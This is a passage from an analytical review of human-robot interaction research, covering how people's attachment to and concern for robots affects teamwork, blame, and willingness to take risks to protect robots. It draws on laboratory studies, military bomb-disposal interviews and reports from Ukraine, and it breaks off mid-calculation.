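A robot may also change how people treat one another. In *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability*, Strohkorb Sebo, Traeger and colleagues (2018) had 105 people, in 35 teams of three, play a railway-building game with a Nao robot called Echo. Each player built one section of track on a tablet, and one bad section made the whole team fail. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including Echo, made two mistakes in 30 rounds. To make the mistakes embarrassing, an experimenter told the teams that children found the game easy.

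In 18 teams, Echo admitted its mistakes, expressed doubts about its abilities, and told stories and jokes. After one mistake, it apologized and said robots make mistakes too. In the other 17 teams, it gave neutral reports on the score, the time and the number of rounds left. The researchers then watched videos of the rounds in which somebody made a mistake.

| Behaviour | Vulnerable robot | Neutral robot |
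|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's own mistake | 71% | 51% |
| Consoling a teammate | 20% | 13% |
| Laughing together | 31% | 19% |
| Blaming the person who made the mistake | 6% | 12% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in blame was not (p = 0.17). Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues interpret the results as a ripple effect, in which one member's openness makes it easier for the others to be open. This is plausible, since a team can't learn from errors its members hide.

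The evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. The researchers compared 16 behaviours among the human players and found three significant differences, all with p-values of about 0.04. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 tests. The published odds ratio and p-value for explaining a mistake are also identical to those for consoling a teammate, although the percentages differ, so one set may be a copying error. On a questionnaire about whether it felt safe to take risks and admit errors in the team, the averages were almost the same (5.62 and 5.53 out of 7).

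It is also unclear whether the vulnerable robot helped or the neutral one did harm. One participant complained that the neutral Echo's repeated announcements of the rounds left and the mistakes made "really stressed me out". A robot that said nothing might have done as well as the vulnerable one. The vulnerable robot also told jokes and stories, so the experiment can't show that admitting mistakes was what helped. The design fixed every team's wins at 22 rounds, so the robots couldn't affect performance.

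### Attachment and team performance

In *Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams Collaborating with Embodied Physical Action Robots*, You and Robert (2018) studied 57 teams that worked with physical robots. Teams with a stronger emotional attachment to their robots performed better and were more "viable", meaning more likely to stay together. Attachment was stronger when people identified with the robots or with the team. The proposed explanation is that people who are attached to a technology put in more effort because they enjoy using it and become more engaged in the task.

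This is the most direct evidence that caring about a robot can improve a team's work, but the direction of causation is uncertain. Experimenters can encourage attachment but can't randomly assign it. A team may grow fond of its robots because they work well, and a team that gets on well may like both its robots and its task. Attachment is also broader than concern. People become attached to phones, brands and sports teams, and can take great care of a car without thinking it has any welfare to protect.

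The same two researchers later found that bonds with robots could also split a team into subgroups that behaved more like two competing teams. Their research, as described by the University of Michigan, included a laboratory study with 88 people and interviews with workers and managers who deal with robots every day. The finding fits the loyalty in the noise experiment, because favouring one's own side helps a team only if everyone agrees on who is on that side, and a person who forms a side with one robot may leave out human colleagues.

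*People work better with robots when they see them as teammates* advises managers not to let a team bond too strongly with a robot it will have only briefly, because the team may feel loss afterwards and work less well with the next robot. In the University of Michigan's *Humans and robots*, Robert warns that people who trust a robot as they trust a colleague may forget that its cameras are recording them.

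### Rescue robots as tools and as team players

The main opposing evidence comes from a rescue simulation. In *Revealing unexpected effects of rescue robots' team-membership in a virtual environment*, Horsch, Smets and colleagues (2013) expected robots to help more as team players than as tools. They had 38 pairs of people search a wrecked virtual office for six victims, with each pair using a flying robot and a ground robot. Partners sat in separate cubicles and talked by walkie-talkie for up to 22 minutes.

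Some pairs used the robots only as tools and tracked the search on a paper map. Others had an interactive map that showed the robots' positions. A third group had the interactive map and robots that also supported collaboration in other ways, such as giving advice. An experimenter secretly played the part of these robots.

Pairs with the plain tools tended to find three victims sooner than the other pairs, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The comparison across all three set-ups was not significant either (p = 0.104). These timing results cover 32 of the 38 pairs, presumably because the other six never found three victims. A broader score, which combined the difficulty of the victims found, the area searched and the obstacles mapped, showed no effect. Making the robots team players brought no detectable benefit and may have slowed the pairs down.

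Horsch and colleagues suggest that the team-playing robots increased mental workload. Reporting a victim on the interactive map took more steps than marking a paper map, and people had to switch between tasks more often. The researchers did not measure workload, so this remains a guess. Pairs also exchanged fewer messages, an average of 37 with the plain tools, 32 with the interactive map and 20 with the full team players. Talking less might have slowed them down, or the map might have made some of the talk unnecessary.

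The experiment provides little evidence about anthropomorphism or concern, because the robots differed in what they did and in the equipment that came with them. A paper map is quick to use whether or not people think of the robot as a colleague. Participants rated the robots that only displayed their positions as more team-like than the full team players. When people listed the robots' good and bad points, only one comment mentioned their speech. A better test would keep the map and the robots' abilities the same and vary only how the experimenter presents the robots. Experimenters have since run simulated missions with personified robots.

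### Who takes responsibility

People may also do less when a robot seems able to share the responsibility. In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) had 292 students collect parts from a storeroom with a partner called Chip, who knew where everything was and carried the bins. Chip was either a man or a robot, and the robot either had a face, hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap or was in a silver box. The man also operated the robot and spoke for it. The instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor.

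Students felt less responsible for the task when working with the human-like robot than with the machine-like one (4.64 against 5.02 on a seven-point scale), and they gave the human-like robot more of the credit (4.50 against 4.13). They felt most responsible (5.24) when the machine-like robot was their subordinate. The robot's appearance did not affect how much they blamed it, and did not significantly change how much they relied on it when something was unclear, such as when a drawer held too few parts of the right colour (p = 0.18).

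Hinds and colleagues recommend machine-like robots for jobs where the robot may be unreliable and people need to stay alert. This makes sense if feeling responsible makes people check more, but the experiment did not show that it does, and every student received the same scores whatever they had done. Also, if people hand over responsibility because a partner seems human, they should hand over most to an actual human, but students who worked with a man felt about as responsible (4.81) as those who worked with robots overall (4.83).

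Twenty years later, Gall and Stanton studied similar questions with an air-traffic game in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (2024). Each of 31 people guided aircraft past a danger zone in 24 missions of up to 40 seconds, while a software agent recommended routes. The agent had a human-like or machine-like picture and a rank of one, two or three stars. Every player had two stars. The human-like agents also greeted the player aloud. All the agents gave equally reliable advice.

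The odds of people accepting a recommendation from a machine-like agent were about two thirds of those for a human-like agent. People also accepted more advice from one-star agents than from three-star ones. They seem to forgive a human-like junior more readily than a machine that outranks them. In hard missions, they blamed the one-star human-like agent less than the one-star machine-like one, by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale. Overall, they blamed the three-star human-like agent more than the one-star human-like agent. In the storeroom, people had also blamed robot supervisors (3.83) more than robot peers (3.07) or subordinates (3.13).

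The findings on rank are shaky, because players did not see a three-star agent as more of a leader than a one-star agent (p = 0.92). The analysis of advice also seems to treat some 8,000 decisions by 31 people as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Gall and Stanton conclude that people took more of the blame themselves, but the questions about blame covered only the agent, so people who blamed it less may have blamed bad luck instead.

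### Which benefits reached performance

These studies suggest that people who treat a robot as a partner might benefit the team by helping the robot when it is stuck, forgiving its failures, working harder, and exchanging information more freely. Few of the studies measured whether the team then did better.

| Study | What changed | Effect on the team's results |
|---|---|---|
| Cameron and colleagues | Liking, clarity, willingness to use the robot | None possible; people watched a video |
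| Fraune | Softer noise for robot teammates | None possible; the computer fixed the wins |
| Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues | Explaining mistakes, consoling, laughing | None possible; every team won 22 rounds |
| Hinds and colleagues | More credit to the robot, less felt responsibility | Not measured; all students got the same scores |
| Gall and Stanton | More advice accepted, less blame in some cases | Game scores not part of the analysis |
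| You and Robert | Stronger attachment | Better performance |
| Horsch and colleagues | Fewer messages, different equipment | Possibly slower; no effect on the broader score |

Only the correlation between attachment and performance is evidence of better results, and effort is the most likely explanation for it. The other benefits could improve or worsen results. Suppose a robot makes an error with ten tasks left, and the team can either forgive it and keep using it or do the tasks by hand with a 60% success rate. Keeping the robot gains the team two successful tasks on average if it succeeds 80% of the time, but loses them two if it succeeds 40% of the time. A human-like face or an apology may make people more forgiving, but they can't judge the robot's reliability from either. An accurate statement of what the robot can't do would help them decide, whether or not they care about the robot.

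## Experiments in which people shield a robot at their own cost

Sending a person to do a robot's dangerous job could get that person killed, which is far worse than the few failed tasks that come from forgiving an unreliable robot. We can roughly estimate how much concern for the robot it would take for someone to make that choice.

### Who should go

Suppose a team must send either a robot or a person to inspect the suspicious package. The package has a 30% chance of destroying the robot, which costs 50 units to replace. It has a 2% chance of hurting a person, a harm the team counts as 5,000 units. The expected costs are

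robot: 0.3 × 50 = 15

person: 0.02 × 5,000 = 100

so the team should send the robot. These numbers are only illustrative.

Now suppose that the person making the choice would have to go if the robot doesn't. They believe that the robot would suffer a loss of W if the package destroyed it, and they give that loss a weight of w. To them, sending the robot costs 15 + 0.3wW, and they will go in its place if

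15 + 0.3wW > 100, or wW > 283

At w = 0.25, W has to be more than about 1,130 units, or 23 times the robot's price. Multiplied by w, that is 283 units, only about 6% of the harm the person would suffer if hurt. The threshold is this low because the package is 15 times as likely to destroy the robot as to hurt the person. If the robot feels nothing, going in its place raises the expected cost by 85 units with no benefit in return.

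The threshold also depends on how dangerous the person thinks the job is.

| Chance of injury, as the person sees it | Expected cost of going | Goes if wW is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 283 |
| 1% | 50 | 117 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 33 |
| 0.3% | 15 | 0 |

Someone who has done many dangerous jobs without getting hurt may think the chance of injury is 0.5% when it is 2%. Very little concern for the robot would then be enough for them to take its place. Experimenters who see a person do this should therefore ask how dangerous the person thought the job was before concluding that they cared a great deal about the robot.

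The team might also have a safer way to spare the robot, such as doing the inspection from a distance with hand tools. If that took 20 units of extra work, anyone with wW above 17 would prefer it to sending the robot. As people's concern for a robot grows, they should therefore start doing extra work for it long before they start taking risks for it.

### A simulated mission with a personified robot

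Seeing a robot suffer can make people feel for it, but experimenters had usually measured this feeling at the end of a session, which doesn't show whether it changes what people do next. In *Band of brothers and bolts*, Wen, Stewart and colleagues (2018) tried to follow people's actions over time as they carried out a range of tasks in a simulation with a robot that was either personified or not.

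According to a release from the University of South Australia (2019), teams with the personified robot were 12% less likely to put it at risk of destruction. They were also more sensitive to its health and to the possibility of seeing it "killed". Mark Billinghurst, one of the researchers, says in the release that people with a personified robot "were willing to take more personal risks". Participants who made little or no use of the robot achieved about as much overall as those who used it, but had to work harder.

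The researchers are more cautious in their abstract, where they call the results preliminary and conclude that empathy can change behaviour so much that the ability to fulfil a mission "may be affected". That conclusion is compatible with similar overall achievement if people made up for the idle robot by doing more work themselves, which they could not do indefinitely on a longer or harder mission.

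The 12% is hard to interpret. If teams with the ordinary robot put it at risk on 50 out of 100 occasions, teams with the personified robot could have done so on 44 (12% fewer) or 38 (12 percentage points fewer). The release doesn't include the rate for the ordinary robot or the number of participants, so readers can't judge how easily chance could have produced the difference.

Even the smaller drop would matter if it carried over to real missions. With the illustrative numbers above, if a person went in the robot's place on six of every 100 missions, there would be one extra injury about every 830 missions on average. About 15 robots would be saved for each extra injury, worth 750 units in total, compared with a loss of 5,000 units from the injury.

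The finding that people who used the robot a lot and people who used it little achieved similar results is weaker than it looks, because participants chose how much to use it. Those who used it little may have been better at the tasks to begin with, in which case a less skilled person who spared the robot would have achieved less.

The evidence on personal risk is even weaker. The release gives no figure for it, and although the extra work was real, the danger was only simulated. The simulation could therefore overstate or understate people's willingness to take risks for a robot. They may be braver when the worst outcome is a bad score, but they may also care less about a robot that exists only on a screen.

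The australiascience.tv headline *Troops are putting themselves in harms way to protect robot mates* made the result sound more alarming by describing people in a simulation as soldiers in danger. The university's release discusses what the findings could mean for soldiers, but calls these people "participants". Some may have been cadets, since the Air Force Academy trains officers, but neither the abstract nor the release identifies them as military personnel.

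The participants may also have protected the robot for practical reasons. A robot with a name and a character can seem more capable, and it makes sense to save capable equipment for later tasks. In the calculation above, this would raise the replacement cost above 50, while wW could stay at zero. Participants may also have played along with the story, as people do when they protect a companion in a video game. The experiment is fair evidence that personifying a robot can make people more reluctant to risk it, but it doesn't show that the participants protected it for its own sake.

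### Choosing between a robot and strangers

In *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (2019), Sari Nijssen and colleagues tested whether people would protect a robot even when human lives were at stake. They used a version of the trolley problem, which Schömbs and colleagues describe. A group of people will die unless the participant sacrifices a single agent, which is a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. Some participants read a neutral description of the agent, and others read one that gave it human qualities.

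People in the study were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans, but less willing to sacrifice an agent with a human-like description. According to Schömbs and colleagues, the description had this effect regardless of the agent's appearance. The blog post *Caring About Robots* (2019) adds that people were less likely to sacrifice human-looking robots. Both accounts can be true if the description reduced people's willingness by about the same amount for every agent and a human-like body reduced it further. IO+'s *A 'sweet' robot?* reports that Nijssen found in her later doctoral research that a robot's behaviour and displays of emotion tend to influence people more than its looks do.

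In a second experiment, stories about a robot's feelings did more to make people treat it like a human than stories about its ability to act on its own initiative. Similarly, in dictator games that Oudah and colleagues ran, people gave more to robots after reading that the robots could feel pain. In the Radboud University release *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), Nijssen warns that people's feelings for human-looking robots can conflict with the robots' purpose of helping people.

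The dilemma is hypothetical and poses no risk to the participant. If the participant spares the robot, strangers die. The experiment therefore shows how people rank a robot against other people, but not what they would give up for it themselves.

Taken literally, a refusal to sacrifice the robot would imply enormous concern for it. If there are five people in the group and the participant counts each death as only 5,000 units, the figure used above for an injury, sparing the robot makes sense only if wW is above 25,000. That is nearly 90 times the threshold for approaching the package, and hardly anyone can care that much about a robot they have just read about.

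A rule against killing is a more likely explanation. *Caring About Robots* notes that most people say they would pull a lever to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but far fewer would push someone to their death to stop it. The robot dilemma also involves actively causing harm. A story about the robot's feelings may lead some participants to apply the rule to the robot. That would change their answers to the dilemma, but it might not make them more willing to face danger for a robot.

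*Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, a paper on the ethical and legal limits of protecting robots, cites the study as showing that some people would hesitate to sacrifice robots to save humans. That is a fair summary of people's answers, but they could act differently in a real situation. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* mentions a suggestion that people become less aware that something is "just a robot" when it stirs their emotions. If so, someone who calmly sacrifices a robot in a questionnaire might hesitate to sacrifice a real one that whines.

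### Which robot to save in an earthquake

In *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*, Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2008) found that people empathized more with robots that looked more human. The researchers showed participants short film clips of four robots, ranging from a vacuum cleaner to an adult-sized android. In some clips, people shouted at the robots or pushed them. Participants then said how sorry they felt for the robot and which of the four they would save in an earthquake.

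Some later work describes this as evidence about risk. Maalouly, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of conversation on altruism*, write that participants "would take greater risks" to save the human-like robots. But the question they quote asks only which robot people would save, and a person could pick the one they like best of the four without being willing to enter a shaking building for any of them. Riek and colleagues mention empathy but not risk in their abstract.

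The answers therefore rank the robots without showing how much people care about any of them. Participants may also have picked the android because it looked the most expensive. Researchers could instead ask what chance of injury people would accept to fetch each robot. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they would show whether people would accept any risk, and whether they would accept more for the more humanlike robots.

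### A robot as a paperweight

Treating a robot as an agent might also disadvantage people who don't care about it at all, because they may not think of using it as an object. In *Mate or weight?*, Law, Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this with a puzzle. Participants had two minutes to take a set of keys from a box that stayed open only while something pressed a button. The button was too far from the box for anyone to hold it down and reach the keys at the same time, so participants had to put a weight on it. They could use anything on the table, but only one object was heavy enough.

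For some participants, this object was Cozmo, the palm-sized robot from the sharing game described earlier. The robot was either switched off or switched on. When on, it blinked, moved its head, greeted the participant and announced when one minute had passed. For the other participants, the only suitable weight was a basket of pencils and small toys. Law and colleagues expected people to be slower to pick up the switched-on robot than the basket.

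The researchers tested 17 students from a class on human-robot interaction and could analyse the results of 13, with four or five in each group. They reported Bayes factors, which measure how well the data fit a difference between two groups compared with no difference. A value of 1 favours neither, and values below 1 favour no difference.

| Comparison | Time until first touch | Time until finished |
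|---|---|---|
| Active robot and basket | 0.71 | 1.56 |
| Switched-off robot and basket | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Active and switched-off robot | 2.81 | 0.76 |

None of these values is far from 1. Even the largest, 2.81, should raise a person's confidence in a difference between the active and the switched-off robot only from 50% to 74%. The paper is also inconsistent about which robot people took longer to touch. Law and colleagues write in the discussion that people may take longer to touch a robot that is off, but in the conclusion that they take longer when it is on. The other results fit the conclusion better, since people touched the switched-off robot sooner than the basket but took about as long to touch the active robot as the basket.

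The evidence that people found the puzzle harder with the active robot than with the basket was somewhat better (a Bayes factor of 7.8). But a robot that talks halfway through a two-minute puzzle may distract people whether or not they see it as an agent. Some participants may also have thought that the experimenters didn't want them to touch an expensive robot. Three of the five people with the switched-off robot, and one with the active robot, said afterwards that they hadn't seen a robot. Several of these people had used Cozmo to solve the puzzle, so they had apparently taken it for an ordinary object.

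Law and colleagues rightly describe the results as inconclusive. Even a clear result would be weak evidence of concern, because resting on a button does Cozmo no harm. Still, if the effect is real, telling people that a robot feels nothing might not remove it. Showing them in advance that they can pick the robot up, wedge it under a door or use it as a shield might be more useful.

### Robot vacuum cleaners

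Outside the laboratory, some people spend time and money on a robot. Law and colleagues write that owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, sometimes did its cleaning themselves to give it a "break". They cite *My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007), but the owners in that study did not say they were giving the robot a rest. They picked things up off the floor before it started work, partly so that small objects wouldn't jam it. Some also called this a token of appreciation, or the least they could do when they worked it so hard.

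Sung and colleagues interviewed 30 Roomba owners, 18 by phone and 12 by email. Twenty-one had named their Roomba, and 18 thought it had intentions, feelings and unique characteristics. Three listed it as a family member when asked who lived in their household. Yet the Roomba is a low disc with no face or voice, and it communicates in beeps. Owners often cited its erratic movement as a sign of personality, as the three-factor theory would predict for a machine that is hard to anticipate. One man thought one of his two Roombas was "crazy" and the other refined, although he knew they ran much the same software.

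The robots created work as well as saving it. Owners had to watch them, rescue them from under chairs and clean their brushes. Most cleaned the brushes nearly every time they used the robot, which took about 15 minutes. Owners often said they worried about a stuck robot or felt sorry for it. Twenty-seven of the 30 households had changed their homes to suit the robot, usually by moving furniture or lifting wires off the floor. One owner threw away a rug because the Roomba kept "getting frustrated" with it, and another bought a new refrigerator that the robot could fit under.

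Most of this effort also served the owners, since a robot that doesn't get stuck cleans more floor, and many owners said their homes were cleaner than before. How owners reacted when a robot broke down is better evidence of something beyond self-interest. One household had "real reservation" about replacing their faulty robot, Spot. A working replacement would have cleaned better, so they must have valued that particular robot. But they may have been attached to it as people are to a wedding ring, without being concerned for its welfare.

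The owners weren't consistently protective, and some let their children and pets ride on the robot. They were also unusually devoted, because Sung and colleagues recruited them from an online forum for Roomba owners and looked for people who had already expressed strong ties to their robots. The interviews show what enthusiasts do for a robot when it mostly takes time and some inconvenience, but not how common this is or whether any of them would accept physical danger for a Roomba.

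### Recent studies and a possible test with real costs

The University of South Australia describes the simulation by Wen and colleagues as the first research to measure how empathy changes people's actions under a simulated threat of harm. There appears to be no published replication, and recent research has mostly returned to measuring reactions. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), viewers reacted to videos of people abusing robots, much as participants did in the study by Yang and colleagues. Some felt sorry for the more human-like robots, and one compared them to a mistreated pet. Others criticised the abuser's character. The viewers didn't have to give anything up to help the robots, so it is unclear whether their anger would have led them to do so.

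Military theorists are debating what to do about attachment. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares teams of humans and AI systems with teams of humans and working animals. It recommends aiming for the trust and effectiveness of good human-animal teams without the emotional attachment that almost always comes with them. Part of the argument is that trust suited to an animal may not suit an AI system, because a fault in one system can spread through a network to many others, while a frightened dog's mistakes are its own. The paper also predicts that armies will have to keep adjusting the balance, because feelings about machines differ somewhat between generations. The argument for caution is reasonable, but the paper contains no experiment showing that attachment has harmed a mission or that an army can have the trust without the attachment.

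Some experiments have asked people to share money with a robot that was in no danger. Maalouly and colleagues had people play a dictator game with a human, a speaker or Telenoid, an android robot, each of which represented future generations. People gave more on average when they played again after talking with their partner, and the type of partner made no significant difference. Everyone had a conversation, so the increase could have come from playing a second time. Participants may also have been thinking of future people when they gave money to the robot. The dictator games run by Oudah and colleagues are better evidence of concern, but nobody had to choose between a robot's safety and their own.

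Researchers could offer people a choice like that without endangering anyone. Suppose participants earn money over many rounds by getting a robot to collect objects from a hazardous area. In each round, the robot has a 30% chance of breaking, and if it breaks, the participant pays 50 cents to replace it. The participant can instead pay a fee to use a disposable machine with no name or face. Someone who cares only about money should pay up to 15 cents, the expected cost of replacing the robot. If someone will pay up to 45 cents, they are paying an extra 30 cents to spare the robot a 30% risk of breaking, so wW is about one dollar.

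Researchers could then assign some participants a personified robot and others the same robot presented as equipment, and compare the most they would pay to protect it. They could promise to immediately replace any broken robot with one that worked just as well, so that participants would have no practical reason to protect it. They could also use a tedious task or a mildly unpleasant noise instead of a fee, to see whether people who will pay 45 cents to spare a robot will also accept some discomfort for it.

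## Bomb-disposal crews and other reports from the field

Bomb-disposal crews regularly make the choice that Wen and colleagues simulated. For her doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 current or former US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they worked with. Press stories had already described crews bonding with their robots, and Carpenter thought these bonds might affect crews' decisions.

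She looked for participants in 2011 through Facebook, LinkedIn, emails to ordnance companies, and flyers in veterans' hospitals and near bases. Introductions from people who had already taken part worked best. The participants, who each received $35, were 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49, with an average of 13 years' service. Fifteen of them were in the Army. Their robots were remote-controlled machines on tracks or wheels that looked nothing like a person or an animal.

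Each participant filled in a questionnaire and then talked with Carpenter for about 40 minutes, in a coffee shop or over Skype. She had 12 prepared questions but followed up whatever seemed important. She asked why they had chosen the work, how they had trained, what they expected of robots, and how they felt about them. She also asked about their decisions when a robot was in immediate danger, and had them define "robot" at the start and again at the end. A colleague analysed the transcripts separately, and two serving bomb-disposal specialists checked the findings.

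The sample can't show how common any attitude is. People who recruit one another may share stories and opinions. Some of the adverts also mentioned "human-robot teamwork", which may have attracted people who already thought of robots as teammates.

### Names, pets and extra hands

In the questionnaire, every participant defined a robot as a tool, device, machine or something mechanical, but many had named their robots. Connor (the names are Carpenter's pseudonyms) said his team had named every one, usually after film stars or musicians, and voted on the names. The crew often slept in their truck with the robot in the aisle, and the youngest member called it Danielle so he would have a woman to cuddle. Brady talked to his robot, Elly, while he worked, and coaxed it with "C'mon honey".

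Carpenter links the names to loneliness, boredom, humour, the age of the crew and the time they had spent with a particular robot. Jed, a Navy team leader, recalled that a younger team had named its robots and an older one hadn't. So a name is weak evidence that anyone thought the robot had a mind. But participants didn't talk this way about their other everyday tools, and Jed thought this was because a robot moves around, seemingly on its own, doing jobs nobody wants.

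Some operators saw the robot as part of themselves. David called it "an extension of my hands". Simon said that you could tell an operator's attitudes from the way the robot worked, and an operator called Edison named his robot Ed. Armstrong said in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a University of Washington news article about the research, that some operators felt a robot's technical faults reflected badly on them. This attachment differs from social concern. In the formula for concern, an operator who feels that a blast has taken off his own hand has lost some of his "own payoff", and w can still be zero.

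After a bomb destroyed his robot, Jed said he was angry at whoever had done it and aware that he was now "one step closer to having to get out of the truck". He was a little melancholy about a robot that had "given its life" for him, but also glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not the crew. "Poor little fella," he added. Ben felt a sense of loss too, though far less than he would feel for a wounded friend. After one of Ben's friends lost a robot in Iraq, somebody put up a sign with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me?"

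This affection did not depend on trust. Aaron said the most common feelings towards the robots were anger and frustration, because they lost radio contact and sometimes drove in circles for no apparent reason. Mino had little confidence in his robot after it kept running out of battery or swerving into things.

### What the crews said about their decisions

Participants told Carpenter that the risk of losing a robot did not affect their decisions. Rashad said that crews use robots "because they're expendable". When Carpenter asked Brady whether a threat to his robot had ever affected a decision, he answered "yes and no". He would rather have the robot than a person in a bomb suit pull on part of a bomb when nobody knew what would happen. He didn't expect to be sad about losing a particular robot, since there were spares. But each robot had its quirks, and after four months with one he was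 reluctant to learn to use another.

Wade also gave a practical reason for looking after Fido, the robot he had named like a dog. He kept it clean, charged and safely stowed, and said he took care of it as well as he did his team members, because if anything happened to it, "it was your turn". Crews can call a robot a teammate and still expect it to take the risks. In a 2010 Army recruitment video that Carpenter describes, a sergeant introduces a robot as the team's fourth member and immediately adds that "he does the dangerous stuff for us".

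These statements deserve considerable weight. The speakers had used robots around real explosives, often for years, and people who told a researcher that they called a robot "honey" were willing to share some of their feelings. But admitting to a pet name is much easier than admitting to having put a colleague at risk for a machine. When one participant checked the findings, he asked Carpenter to change his remark that you "always" have problems with robots to say that you "can" have them. If people soften a complaint about equipment, they may also soften an account of their own judgement. They may also have hesitated for a few seconds without noticing.

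Armstrong quotes Carpenter's main reason for still expecting an effect: "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." Carpenter also worried about robots still in development. The military wanted machines that could climb stairs and cross rough ground, and these might look more like people or animals. Her dissertation cites research in which people formed stronger bonds with those they spent more time near, and her own participants were more likely to name a robot they had worked with longer. She thought that seeing the robot as part of themselves could also affect operators' decisions.

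Her first reason is a general claim about people, and the interviews provide little support for it. Even if it is true, the effect may not be harmful, since attachment might only lead a crew to charge the batteries more carefully. The worry about lifelike robots is harder to dismiss, because these crews had no experience with them. Carpenter mentions an experiment which suggests that people see humanlike robots less as extensions of themselves than they do machine-like ones. A humanlike bomb-disposal robot might therefore seem less like an extra pair of hands and more like somebody else. Denials from crews who worked with tracked machines are weak evidence of how people would treat it.

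### The funeral at Taji

In a much-repeated story, soldiers gave a robot a military funeral at Taji, a base north of Baghdad. The earliest traceable source is an anonymous Reddit comment, which Schroeder quoted in the Daily Dot after Carpenter's research made the news. The commenter wrote that some soldiers they had worked with lost a MARCbot, a small remote-controlled robot, and gave it a Purple Heart, a Bronze Star and a full burial with a 21-gun salute. In the part Schroeder quotes, the commenter doesn't claim to have been there.

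Later versions are more elaborate. The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* describes the medals and salutes as honours that more than one US military robot has received. The anthropology magazine Sapiens calls the robot Boomer, adds a bugler playing "Taps", and dates the medals to 2013. That date is doubtful because US combat forces had left Iraq in 2011. It may instead be the year of the Reddit comment.

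Something like the funeral may well have happened. Carpenter told Armstrong that some of her interviewees said they had held a funeral for a robot. Three years earlier, *The Hurt Blocker* (Macmillan, 2010) had reported that soldiers sent many destroyed robots back from Iraq draped in American flags, with letters. One letter described the last days of a robot called Gordon, which had been searching an intersection when a bomb went off about ten feet away.

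If the Taji story is true, soldiers spent time and ammunition honouring a robot, perhaps in grief or as a joke, and quite possibly both. But the story isn't evidence that they had protected the robot, because they held the funeral after losing it. If they had sent it towards a bomb, they had used it as the Army intended.

A bomb-disposal technician may have been very fond of Scooby-Doo, another robot from Iraq, but he evidently still sent it near explosives. Ted Bogosh, who ran a robot repair shop near Baghdad, recalled the technician walking in with the robot's remains in a small box. A 2007 blog post, *soldiers in iraq emotionally attach to*, reproduces the story from a Washington Post article by Joel Garreau.

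### The mine-clearing test

Garreau's article is also the earliest traceable source for a story about an officer who stopped a test out of pity. SupraMario's forum post *Nerds on the battle feild....sorta* copied the article with its original title, *Bots on The Ground*, and its date, 6 May 2007. Three days after that date, New Atlas' *The inhumane treatment of robots* (2007) retold the story and credited the Washington Post.

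Mark Tilden once told the Independent's Charles Arthur that he wanted to build machines "that will go where we don't want to". He designed a robot with many legs that cleared mines by stepping on them. In a passage quoted in Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine*, the robot lost a leg each time it set off a mine, then got up and carried on. When it was dragging itself along on its last leg, the Army colonel in command ordered the test stopped, calling it "inhumane". Tilden was delighted with how well the robot was working and couldn't see what was wrong.

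The passage doesn't name the colonel, and it reads like Tilden's side of the story. If accurate, it is the clearest example in these reports of sympathy changing a professional's decision. The robot had no human face or life story, so the way it moved was apparently enough to evoke sympathy. But the colonel only ended a test, and nobody had to cross the minefield in the robot's place. He might have let the robot continue if soldiers had been waiting behind it. The story is therefore evidence that pity can lead people to stop a robot from doing its job when little is lost by stopping.

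### Stuck robots in Ukraine and on the street

The war in Ukraine gives people far more chances to rescue robots. Ukrainian ground robots made 31,398 runs in October 2026 alone, according to *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026). Mukhina also reports that two local cyclists saw a robot stuck in the mud, found a rope and pulled it out.

Even in the best-documented rescue, the motive is hard to establish. Ukrinform's *На Сумщині цивільна врятувала два українські наземні роботи* (2026) describes a video from Ukraine's 71st Airmobile Brigade. A woman was cycling in the Sumy region when she saw two military robots. One had hit a mine and the other had come to tow it, but the soldiers controlling them remotely couldn't line them up. She realised the robots were Ukrainian, stopped, and helped guide one while the soldiers advised her. After she left, the soldiers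 attached the damaged robot and brought both back to base. The brigade said she simply couldn't ride past.

Two days later, Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"СВ": Военные ВСУ заставили пенсионерку эвакуировать НРТК с линии фронта* (2026) gave a very different account. The newspaper, which belongs to the Russian government, cited a channel linked to Russian forces. In this version, the soldiers were afraid to attach the tow cable themselves, so they stopped an elderly woman on a bicycle and ordered her to do it. Each side has an obvious interest in its own version, but neither mentions pity for the robots. In the Ukrainian account, the woman stopped after recognising whose robots they were, so she may have been helping her country's army.

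In another incident, a local cyclist cleared obstacles from the path of a National Guard robot in an active combat zone, and the robot finished its mission. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (2026) gives no motive. It reports that the 71st Brigade thanked the cyclist but urged civilians to stay out of combat areas. The brigade told Ukrinform that it is better to spend hours on a job than to risk a life where a machine can do the work.

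Armies also have good practical reasons to get their robots back. Vivdych (2026), in *A Ukrainian ground robot hauls up to 500 kg*, describes a machine that can tow broken robots back for repair, so that nobody has to go and fetch them. Some robots also carry wounded soldiers, and freeing one of these would save a human life. Murdoch (2026), in *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, reports Russian drone and artillery attacks on such robots.

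A passer-by who frees a delivery robot has fewer practical reasons to help than a bomb-disposal crew has. They don't own the robot, won't need it tomorrow and usually aren't waiting for the parcel. Sympathy is therefore a more likely motive, though not the only one, as the role-play by Yu and colleagues showed. But pushing a robot through snow is seldom very dangerous.

### Why a rescue doesn't reveal its motive

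Suppose a bomb-disposal robot gets stuck beside a package, and the crew will lose it unless someone walks out to free it. With the costs from the earlier example, the walk costs 100 units on average, a new robot costs 50, and each job done by hand instead of with a robot costs an extra 85. The cost of leaving the robot is then roughly

50 + 85n + c + wW

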